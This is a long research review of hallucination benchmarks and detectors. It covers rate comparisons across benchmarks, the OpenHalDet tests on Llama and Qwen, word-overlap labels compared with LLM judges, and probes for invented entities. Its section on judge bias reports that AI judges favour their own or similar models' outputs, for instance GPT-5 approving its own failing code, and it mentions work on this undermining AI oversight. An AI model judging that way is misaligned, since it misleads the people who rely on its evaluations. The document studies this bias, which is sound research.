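| Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 | 26% and 81% | 79.5% and 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 26% and 49% | 79.5% and 60.0% |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 28% and 94% | 77.1% and 76.8% |

The first two orderings reverse. In the third, a gap of 66 points almost disappears, but the benchmarks tested different versions of both models. AA-Omniscience tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while HalluHard tested GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The versions of Opus also differ (4.1 and 4.5).

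RIKER and AA-Omniscience also rank two open-weight models in opposite orders. MiniMax M2 fabricated answers far less often than Llama 3.1 405B on RIKER, but on AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues put Llama 3.1 405B among the models with low hallucination rates and describe MiniMax M2's rate as elevated. Both benchmarks reward abstention, so the denominator cannot be the whole explanation. The tasks also differ, since only RIKER supplies documents.

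Open-weight models don't consistently hallucinate more than closed ones either. GLM-5.2 had a lower rate than all three closed models in the June list. On HalluHard, the open-weight models have much higher rates than the best closed ones, but similar rates to Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5-mini (75.9%).

The two benchmarks agree more closely when their rates use similar denominators. HalluHard mostly counts errors among the claims a model makes, so the closest AA-Omniscience figure is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. By that measure, Haiku is worst at 58%, followed by GPT-5 at 56% and Opus at 46%, the same order as on HalluHard. Three models could line up this way by chance, and the gap between Haiku and GPT-5 is small. Even so, these figures are better evidence of how reliable the models' answers are than the headline rates (26% for Haiku, 81% for GPT-5 and 49% for Opus), which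 reflect how often each model abstains.

Comparisons within one benchmark are safer if the models answered the same questions under the same settings. For example, GLM-4.7's rate was lower than Kimi K2's in all four HalluHard domains, but only by two to four points. To let readers compare model families across benchmarks, benchmark developers would need to publish how many of each model's responses were correct, partially correct, wrong or abstentions, over the same full set of prompts. Readers could then calculate the rate with whichever denominator suits their purpose.

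## OpenHalDet: how far detector tests rest on Llama and Qwen

A detector's accuracy, like a hallucination rate, depends on both the model and the benchmark. Measuring the model's effect requires running the same detectors on several models, but most papers that propose a detector do this only on a small scale. For their benchmark OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues recorded which models the source papers for 16 detectors had used, then reran all 16 on newer Llama and Qwen models.

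### The models in earlier papers

A detector's backbone is the model whose outputs or internal states it works on. Li and colleagues list the backbones in 17 rows, including one for each of the two versions of SelfCheckGPT. The rows represent fewer than 17 independent choices, because they come from only 13 papers. One paper accounts for both SelfCheckGPT rows, and another for the rows on four uncertainty measures: perplexity, lexical similarity, LN-Entropy and SAR.

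| Backbone family | Rows (of 17) | Papers (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 13 | 10 |
| OPT | 8 | 5 |
| OpenAI's GPT | 3 | 2 |
| Falcon | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 2 |
| Phi | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma | 1 (supplementary analysis only) | 1 |

All ten papers in the first row used Llama itself, so the count does not depend on models derived from it, such as Vicuna and WizardLM. The three papers without Llama used GPT-3, Anthropic's early models, and older models such as T5.

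The concentration is on one developer, since Meta made both Llama and the earlier OPT series. In five of the 13 papers, all or nearly all the backbones were Meta's models or derivatives of them. Qwen appears only in the paper on ICR Probe, a 2025 detector. Qwen's prominence in hallucination research is therefore recent, and the older results come from tests on Llama and OPT. Li and colleagues picked well-known detectors that they could reproduce, so the 13 papers aren't a random sample of the field.

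Two detector papers from 2026 show how much the choice of test models still varies. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) measure how widely a model's internal states spread out as it reads a text, on the theory that an unsupported claim adds conflicting signals. They aimed to test whether the method works across model families, but all three of their models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, descend from Llama. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 on one dataset and 0.57 to 0.62 on RAGTruth's summaries.

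Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of models: two Llama models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Mistral-Nemo, but no Qwen. Their detector, SinkProbe, uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the next one. Some tokens attract far more attention than others, and SinkProbe detects unusual concentrations. It beat six related detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it ranked first on three models but fifth of seven detectors on Phi-3.5. That gap is smaller than the variation between repeated splits of the data, so it may be chance.

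### Why researchers keep choosing the same models

Availability explains much of the choice of models in older papers. Most of the 13 papers came out in 2024 or earlier, when Llama was the obvious open-weight family to study and the current Qwen models did not exist. Availability doesn't explain why so few of them added Mistral or Falcon, whose weights were also available by then.

Li and colleagues say they chose their models for their popularity. On 7 May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 10.8 million downloads in the past month for Qwen3-8B and 9.7 million for Llama-3.1-8B, so a detector that works on these models is useful to many people. But all eight models in their download table are from Llama or Qwen, so the table doesn't show whether Gemma or Mistral is less popular. The most downloaded of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B with 14.2 million, isn't in the benchmark. Li and colleagues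 also caution that downloads are only a rough guide to how much people use a model.

Memory limits the size of the backbone more than the choice of family. SinkProbe needs the attention weights for every pair of tokens in each of Mistral-Nemo's 1,280 attention heads. For a text of 2,048 tokens, storing these weights at two bytes each takes about 11 GB, on top of about 24 GB for the model. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the storage for attention weights to about 43 GB. Binkowski and colleagues used graphics cards with 48 and 80 GB, which helps explain why their largest model has 12 billion parameters. But Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Falcon all include models that small, so memory is no reason to leave those families out.

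Comparability with earlier papers is a stronger reason, and each paper that uses the same models gives later papers more reason to use them too. Raimondi and colleagues justify their three backbones as representative of the families "commonly used in prior hallucination-detection work". They also took some comparison scores from earlier papers. On RAGTruth, they could compare their method with only one other detector for Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, because the papers on the other detectors had not reported those results. If they had chosen Gemma, they would have had to run every competing detector themselves.

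Borrowed scores also repeat earlier errors. The D-Score paper reports identical AUROCs for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on perplexity and two entropy measures (53.22%, 56.90% and 53.80%). Two different models are unlikely to match exactly on all three, so somebody probably entered one model's results for both.

Existing code ties researchers to particular models less than it used to. OpenHalDet loads models through a standard software library that supports many families, and it applies each model's own chat format automatically. To test another model, researchers still have to generate and label new answers. Llama-3.2-3B took about seven minutes on one data-center GPU to sample five extra answers to each of 100 prompts. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would take about 12 hours, which is manageable for a small model from another family. A 70B model needs much more compute, and Li and colleagues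 ran theirs on only seven of the 17 datasets.

Researchers can run a much wider test if they skip the generation step. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) fitted probes to 25 models from five families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model read true and false answers from existing datasets, so the researchers didn't have to collect or label new ones. The probes' AUROC rose with model size, from 0.86–0.91 for models under 2B to about 0.98 for the largest Llama.

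However, ready-made answers, like HaluEval's induced errors, may not produce the same internal states as a model's own mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on ready-made answers. When they scored 817 answers the model had written itself, using the difference between its average internal states for false and true answers, the AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. Their results on 25 models are therefore good evidence that the method works on many families when the answers are supplied, but weak evidence that it would catch those models' own hallucinations.

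### Sixteen detectors on Llama and Qwen

OpenHalDet uses natural errors. Four backbones answered prompts from all 17 datasets: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each backbone, Li and colleagues ran all the detectors on the same labeled answers, so differences between detectors on that backbone do not come from the prompts or labels.

The next table gives the AUROC on question answering, averaged over eight datasets, for eight of the 17 detector versions. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are probes. Self-evaluation asks the model whether its answer is correct. The SelfCheckGPT version here uses a second model to look for contradictions between sampled answers.

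| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
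| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

The best detector is PRISM on Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA on Qwen3-8B and MIND on the other two models. The semantic entropy probe scores 9 points higher than self-evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B and 12 points lower on Qwen3-8B. A researcher choosing between these two methods would recommend the probe after testing only Llama-3.1-8B, but self-evaluation, which needs no training, after testing only Qwen3-8B.

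Most of this reversal comes from the drop in the probe's score. Qwen3-8B's average includes a HotpotQA test set that appears to be tiny, on which self-evaluation scored 0.97. Without HotpotQA, self-evaluation scores almost the same on the two models (0.732 and 0.740), while the probe still drops from 0.817 to 0.649. The probe's score falls by 15 to 27 points on six of the seven remaining datasets.

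The name of this probe is misleading here. Its inventors trained it to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids sampling several. Li and colleagues trained it directly on hallucination labels, so their version is a simple linear classifier that uses the last available layer. The choice of layer could partly explain its poor results on Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues found that the most informative layer was the 14th in Llama-3.1-8B, the 16th in Mistral-7B and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B, so a fixed rule for choosing the layer can suit one model better than another.

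But the layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. SAPLMA also reads the last available layer, and it scores almost the same on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues found that moving a linear probe from the last layer to the best one raised its AUROC by only 0.034 on average. They improved a similar semantic entropy probe by about as much just by penalizing large weights more heavily in training. SAPLMA's result shows that Qwen3-8B's internal states contain a usable signal. The weaker probe may have missed it because its settings did not suit that model.

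Some of the ranking holds across all four backbones. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are always among the top five of the 17 versions, and SAPLMA is always first or second. Testing on more families does not by itself make a detector accurate. ICR Probe, the only detector whose source paper included Qwen and Gemma as well as Llama, scores just 0.58 to 0.61.

The backbone that suits a detector best can also change with the task. On RAGTruth's prompts, self-evaluation does best on Llama-3.1-8B (0.730) and is close to chance on Qwen3-14B (0.540), the opposite of its results on question answering. Even among the models in this benchmark, then, self-evaluation does not work better on Qwen across all tasks.

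### Faults in the published scores

Several oddities in the published scores affect comparisons between backbones.

The AUROC scores for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA are all multiples of 1/128. AUROC compares each hallucinated answer with each correct one and counts a tie as half, so a test set with 64 such pairs, for example from eight answers of each kind, would produce this pattern. The same dataset supplied 996 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B.

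LN-Entropy is supposed to measure uncertainty over several sampled answers. On Qwen3-8B, its AUROC is identical to perplexity's on 13 of the 17 datasets. When the probabilities of the sampled answers are missing, OpenHalDet's code uses the probability of the main answer instead, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. This probably happened here, so the scores don't show how well LN-Entropy works on Qwen3-8B.

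HaloScope, another detector based on internal states, has identical scores for the two smaller Llama models on nine datasets. A copying error seems the most likely cause, as in the D-Score paper.

Li and colleagues use the test labels to decide which end of a detector's scale means "hallucinated", so none of the AUROCs is below 0.5. If a detector ranks answers backward and has an AUROC of 0.40, they reverse its scores and report 0.60. This has little effect on the strong detectors, but for the weak ones it could hide that a high score signals a hallucination on one backbone and a correct answer on another. Someone using such a detector on a new model would not know which way to read its scores.

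### Differences within and between families

The semantic entropy probe's scores vary almost as much within the Llama family as between Llama and Qwen. It scores 0.810 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.658 on Llama-3.2-3B, a gap of 15 points, while the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B is 16. On the five question-answering datasets that Li and colleagues also tested with Llama-3.3-70B, the probe averages 0.67 on the 3B model, 0.85 on the 8B and 0.78 on the 70B, so size alone doesn't explain the variation within Llama.

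Other detectors vary less. The published scores allow a rough comparison if we leave out HotpotQA, LN-Entropy and HaloScope. For the remaining 15 detector versions, the average change in AUROC on question answering is:

| Change of backbone | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B | 2.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B | 4.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B | 6.2 points |

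Changing family has a larger effect than changing model within a family, but the difference between the last two rows is small. The figures cover only two families, with one pair of models from each, so they cannot show how large the changes would be for Gemma or GLM.

The detectors that compare the text of sampled answers show a clearer pattern by model family. Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the samples share, and both versions of SelfCheckGPT do better on each Llama model than on either Qwen model. One possible reason, which Li and colleagues do not test, is that the Qwen models repeat their errors more consistently, which would leave these detectors with less disagreement to find.

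The choice between types of detector can therefore depend on the model family. On Llama-3.2-3B, text-only detectors average 0.661 over all tasks and internal-state detectors average 0.659, so using the model's internal states doesn't help on average. On Qwen3-8B, text-only detectors average 0.606 and internal-state detectors average 0.650. These averages mix strong and weak detectors, and the best internal-state detectors beat the best text-only ones on all four backbones.

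Small changes in ranking are often noise. For Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues estimated the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test answers. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 answers, the AUROC for perplexity is accurate to within about 0.02. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with only 33 test answers, perplexity's AUROC is 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.77. These estimates don't include variation from generating new answers or retraining the detectors.

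The backbones also make errors on different questions, and filtering makes their detector scores even harder to compare, as it does their hallucination rates. Binkowski and colleagues dropped answers that ran too long or that their judge could not verify, which removed 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to HaluEval questions but 0.3% of Mistral-Nemo's. A difference in AUROC between those two models could come partly from which answers remained.

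### Refitting a method or transferring a detector

Seven of the 16 detectors in OpenHalDet have parameters that need fitting, including all four probes in the table above. Li and colleagues fitted these separately for each backbone and dataset, using 60% of that backbone's labeled answers. SAPLMA's scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B therefore come from different classifiers with the same design and training procedure. The scores show that the method works on both models, but not that a classifier trained on Llama would recognize Qwen's hallucinations.

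Both models happen to represent each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, so the Llama classifier would accept Qwen's numbers without an error message, but the positions in the two lists would not correspond. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) names this among the main difficulties of using internal states. It proposes compressing the states to a common size so that researchers can reuse a detector more easily, but a common size alone would not remove the mismatch.

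SinkProbe and the probes that Lee and colleagues fitted to 25 models have the same limit, because the researchers trained a new classifier for each model. To test whether a trained detector transfers, researchers must keep its parameters fixed and change the model, as CHORD did.

The other nine detectors in OpenHalDet, such as perplexity and self-evaluation, need no training, so the same formula applies to every backbone. They still need a threshold to flag an answer, and AUROC doesn't test whether a threshold carries over from one model to another. Suppose perplexity is usually about 1.2 for correct answers and 1.5 for hallucinated ones on one model, but 1.6 and 2.0 on another. The detector could have the same AUROC on both, but a threshold of 1.4 would work well on the first model and flag nearly every answer on the second.

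Refitting a detector for a model from a family outside the benchmark requires collecting and labeling that model's answers, and the best method can depend on how many are labeled. Lee and colleagues found that a probe restricted to three combinations of the model's internal numbers beat one that used them all when there were 200 labeled examples or fewer, while the full probe did better from 500 examples. A ranking based on thousands of labeled Llama answers may therefore not hold for a team with 200 labeled answers from GLM.

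Li and colleagues limit their claims to the selected Llama and Qwen models under OpenHalDet's procedure and do not claim "universal generalization to all open-weight LLMs". Even within those two families, the results give more support for choosing SAPLMA or MIND to train on a new model than for expecting any particular score.

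## A study of 37 models: whether detection metrics and labels hold across families

A detector's AUROC measures how well its scores match a set of labels, so errors in the labels distort it. For large datasets, researchers usually get labels from an automatic metric. The metric may be a formula that compares each answer with a reference answer, or a language model acting as judge, as in OpenHalDet. If the metric's errors differ from model to model, they distort both detector tests and measured hallucination rates.

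*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared hallucination detection metrics using 37 open-weight models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The models come from five families: OPT and Llama from Meta, Phi from Microsoft, Gemma from Google and OLMo from Ai2. The published list names only 31 of them, and 18 of those are Meta's. The list includes no Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek or GLM models.

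The models answered questions from TruthfulQA and continued conversations from FaithDial, in which each reply should stick to a supplied passage. Kulkarni and colleagues used five decoding methods (rules for choosing the next token): greedy decoding (the same as temperature 0), beam search (which compares several likely continuations), and three kinds of random sampling. Two more datasets, Begin and HaluEval, provided responses that were already labeled.

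The metrics fall into six groups:

- *Word overlap* with the reference or source: ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU and Knowledge-F1
- *Similarity of meaning*: BERTScore and Knowledge-BERTScore, which compare numerical representations of the words
- *UniEval*: trained evaluators of a response's consistency with the facts and its grounding in the source
- *Q²*: a method that writes questions about the response and checks whether the source gives the same answers
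- *Classifiers and judges*: Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, and a "GPT-4" judge, which was in fact the smaller GPT-4o-mini
- *An ensemble* of five of these metrics

### Agreement with existing labels

The table shows how well six metrics matched the labels in the three parts of Begin and in HaluEval. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated and clean responses according to how common each is. The last row shows roughly the score for flagging every response.

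| Metric | Begin, CMU-DoG | Begin, TopicalChat | Begin, Wikipedia | HaluEval, dialogue | HaluEval, questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
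| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| *Flag everything* | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The GPT-4 judge had the highest average score and never scored below 0.66. Critic did well on Begin, which resembles its training data, but poorly on HaluEval. Several of the other high scores are misleading. About 83% of the CMU-DoG responses are hallucinated, and UniEval's consistency metric scored 0.75 there by flagging 2,949 of 2,950 responses. On TopicalChat, even the GPT-4 judge did worse than flagging every response would have.

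The metrics also agreed little with one another. On Begin, UniEval's consistency score was negatively correlated with the GPT-4 judge's verdicts.

None of these labeled responses came from the 37 models. Begin's came from GPT-2, T5 and two other older systems, and ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request. The study therefore can't show whether a metric is as accurate on Gemma's text as on Llama's. For the 37 models, it shows only how the metrics' scores change with size, training and decoding.

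### Model size and Gemma's abstentions

Scores did not improve steadily with model size. Critic's trend on TruthfulQA even conflicted with its trend on FaithDial. Kulkarni and colleagues write that only the GPT-4 judge showed a significant effect of size on both datasets, but their published p-values for ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU, Q² and UniEval's groundedness metric are also below 0.05 on both. These tests show that scores differ between size groups, not that larger models do better. Most metrics showed less hallucination after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) and with greedy decoding or beam search.

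How well the Gemma models did depended on the metric. They often abstained, which lowered their Knowledge-BERTScore because an abstention has little in common with the source. They scored better with Critic and the GPT-4 judge.

The GPT-4 judge's instructions also introduced a bias. They listed five verdicts, two of which counted as hallucination: the response disagrees with the reference, or it is consistent with the reference but adds to it. A model that adds true details would therefore get a higher hallucination rate than one that gives only the answer.

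### How word-overlap labels penalize long answers

Labels based on word overlap have a similar problem. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that series has m words,

ROUGE-L = 2m / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Researchers often label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3. Suppose the question is "Which river flows through Vienna?" and the reference is "Danube". Two correct answers get opposite labels:

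| Answer | Words | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Danube." | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | correct |
| "The river that flows through the city of Vienna is the Danube." | 12 | 2/13 = 0.15 | hallucinated |

With a one-word reference, no answer longer than five words can pass. At a threshold of 0.5, which several detector papers use, the limit is three words. But short wrong answers can pass. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al.) gives the example of a question about the number of episodes in a television season. The answer "23 episodes" shares half its words with the reference, "24 episodes", so it scores 0.5.

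Now suppose that model A always answers in the short style and model B in the long one, and that each answers 60 of 100 such questions correctly. By the labels, A's hallucination rate is 40% and B's is 100%. A detector that only recognizes B's style would seem to work well, with an AUROC of (100 + 20)/140, or 0.86. It scores B's 100 answers above the 60 labeled correct, and it gives A's 40 wrong answers the same score as those 60, which counts as half. Measured against the true labels, its AUROC is 0.5.

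### Detector scores under better labels

Janiak and colleagues measured this effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets and were told to be as brief as possible. The researchers labeled the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and tested the same detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets. The EigenScore and effective rank detectors measure how spread out a model's internal states are.

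| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length was a better detector than any other method on both models under ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy was clearly better than length under the judge's labels. Among published detectors, perplexity's score fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to one dataset. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% fall because they divide by the lower score, but it is about 31% of the original score.

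The choice of labels also changes which model a detector seems to work better on. Perplexity works slightly better on Mistral than on Llama with ROUGE-L labels, but with the judge's labels it works much better on Llama and is not far above chance on Mistral.

Answer length carries some information, since wrong answers tend to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral under the judge's labels, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. But a detector based on length can't distinguish a detailed correct answer from a rambling wrong one.

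*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proved that such label errors skew the ranking of detectors when the labels and a detector share a bias, such as a dependence on length. Errors unrelated to a detector's scores may pull its AUROC toward 0.5 but do not systematically favor one detector over another. In tests on four models, detectors based only on length did well under word-overlap labels and came last under language-model judges.

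The relationship between a detector's scores and answer length varies by detector and by model. Janiak and colleagues found that perplexity's correlation with answer length was 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral. The same biased labels can therefore raise a detector's measured performance on one family and lower it on another.

Even with better labels, a dataset is flawed if the answers themselves reveal the label. *PARALLAX* reports tests of 22 detectors on 12 open-weight models from six families, with controls for such flaws. Most established detectors performed near chance. Only two probes, SAPLMA and the new DRIFT, consistently did better.

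### How the labels change the comparison of models

The next table shows the share of answers that each method labeled correct, without examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Llama, ROUGE-L | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 24.2% | 7.8% | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| SQuAD | 20.2% | 5.8% | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| TriviaQA | 58.8% | 29.0% | 71.1% | 64.8% |

On SQuAD, Llama's measured accuracy is more than three times Mistral's with ROUGE-L but about the same with the judge. On TriviaQA, the gap is 30 points with ROUGE-L and 6 with the judge.

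Janiak and colleagues counted abstentions as hallucinations, which hides a difference between the models. On SQuAD, Llama abstained on 447 of 4,150 questions and Mistral on 116. Without the abstentions, about 64% of Llama's responses and 72% of Mistral's were wrong.

### The case for a language model as judge

A language model used as a judge can recognize a correct answer in a long sentence, and its labels usually match people's better than labels based on word overlap do. Santilli and colleagues had four annotators check each of 450 answers, and the labels from judge models matched theirs most closely. Janiak and colleagues had people check 200 of Mistral's answers. Of the answers that ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, labeled as hallucinated, 40% were, compared with 74% of those the judge model labeled that way. These percentages don't apply to typical answers, because the researchers chose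 the sample to study disagreements between the two methods.

A judge's accuracy can depend on where the answers come from. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 ready-made answers from TruthfulQA. The model rejected 83 correct answers and accepted only four wrong ones.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested the same judge, GPT-5 mini, on answers written by models. They gave 300 questions to Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and a person labeled all 900 answers for factual errors. With a suitable prompt, GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels on 88% of Llama's answers, 89% of Gemma's and 81% of Mistral's.

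The judge's prompt affects the measured hallucination rate as much as the choice of judge does. Valjakka and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which counts anything missing from the reference as a hallucination, with a factual one, which allows true additions. The table shows the hallucination rate each judge would produce, calculated from its published errors.

| Labels from | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
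|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict prompt | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual prompt | 40.0% | 29.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual prompt | 47.0% | 32.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual prompt | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

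With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 98% of Mistral's correct answers and 66% of Llama's. Mistral wrote longer answers, so it probably added more details missing from the references. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly did not flag such additions even under the strict prompt, so two strong judges can apply the same instruction differently.

Even with the best threshold for each model, word overlap agreed only moderately with the human labels, and less than the better judges did. The best ROUGE-L thresholds were 0.06 for Llama, 0.07 for Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5, and no single threshold suits all three models.

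Judges can also inflate detector scores. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when the test labels came from a language model, detectors that were also based on language models looked better than they were. Santilli and colleagues warn of the same problem if one model serves as both detector and judge.

### Whether judges favor their own family

The smaller judges in the table were more lenient toward some model families than others, but they did not clearly favor their own. With the factual prompt, the Llama judge missed 63% of Llama's hallucinated answers, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. It would rank Mistral best of the three, although the human annotator found that Mistral hallucinated most. The Gemma judge was also most lenient toward Mistral.

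Other studies did find favoritism, mostly on other tasks. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families choose between pairs of responses to open-ended requests. A judge might prefer its own family's responses because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's responses. Gemma's responses got 54% of the available support from the Gemma judge and an average of 46% from the other three. This gap was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama.

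Familiarity may explain part of judges' preference for text from their own family. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to such text, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. Familiarity would also explain why hiding the writer's name has little effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, in a test on medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers.

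Checking a fact is less subjective than choosing the better response, but models can favor their own output even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether code would pass tests whose results were already known. They compared how often each judge approved its own failing code with how often it approved failing code from unrelated families. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own, though it made few such mistakes because it was the most accurate judge overall. The ratio was 2.2 for Qwen3 4B, 1.3 for Llama 4 Maverick and slightly below 1 for Gemma 3 12B. On a second benchmark, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

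*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is closer to hallucination labeling, because its judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

The evidence for open-weight judges is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant preference in Llama, Qwen or Sarvam judges after adjusting for answer quality.

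A judge from outside the tested families could still rank the models incorrectly, even though it would avoid direct favoritism. Qwen2.5-7B wrote none of the answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected, yet it gave Mistral a slightly lower hallucination rate than Llama. The human annotator gave Mistral the higher rate.

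## Probes for invented entities: detectors that read other models' text

Careful labeling is expensive, so it would help if answers labeled for one model could be used to build detectors for others. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) labels long answers from five open-weight models and trains probes to find the invented details. It then tests each probe on text written by the other four models, and the probe's AUROC usually changes by only a few hundredths. A detector may therefore not need to run on the model that wrote the text.

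### Labels for names, dates and citations

The prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for facts, and LongFact++, a new set about ten times as large. They ask for as many names, numbers and dates as possible about specialized topics, notable people, research papers and landmark court cases. Each model wrote one answer per prompt.

Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, such as people, organizations, dates, quantities and citations. It marked each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated. They gave every token in an entity that entity's label.

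An entity has to be real and correct in context. When an error lay in the relation between real things, Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Most marked spans are shorter, with a median of five tokens.

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two ways. A person independently labeled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them, although with so few entities the true figure could be from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

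These two kinds of mistake affect the probes' scores differently. Claude gave the right label to every inserted error it marked, so it missed only the errors it never marked. The tests on long answers score only marked entities, so they leave out the missed errors. They do include true entities that Claude wrongly flagged, and count them as hallucinations. If these made up a fifth of all flagged entities, and a perfect probe scored them like any other true entity, its AUROC would be only 0.90. The best probes already score about 0.90, so either wrong flags are rarer than that or the probes have learned to repeat some of them. They might, for example, flag obscure facts that are true but hard to confirm online.

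### Linear probes and LoRA probes

The linear probe reads one layer, about 95% of the way through the model. For token i, that layer produces a list of numbers hᵢ, and the probe computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe learns only 4,097 numbers. An entity's score is the highest pᵢ among its tokens, because an error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits might be wrong.

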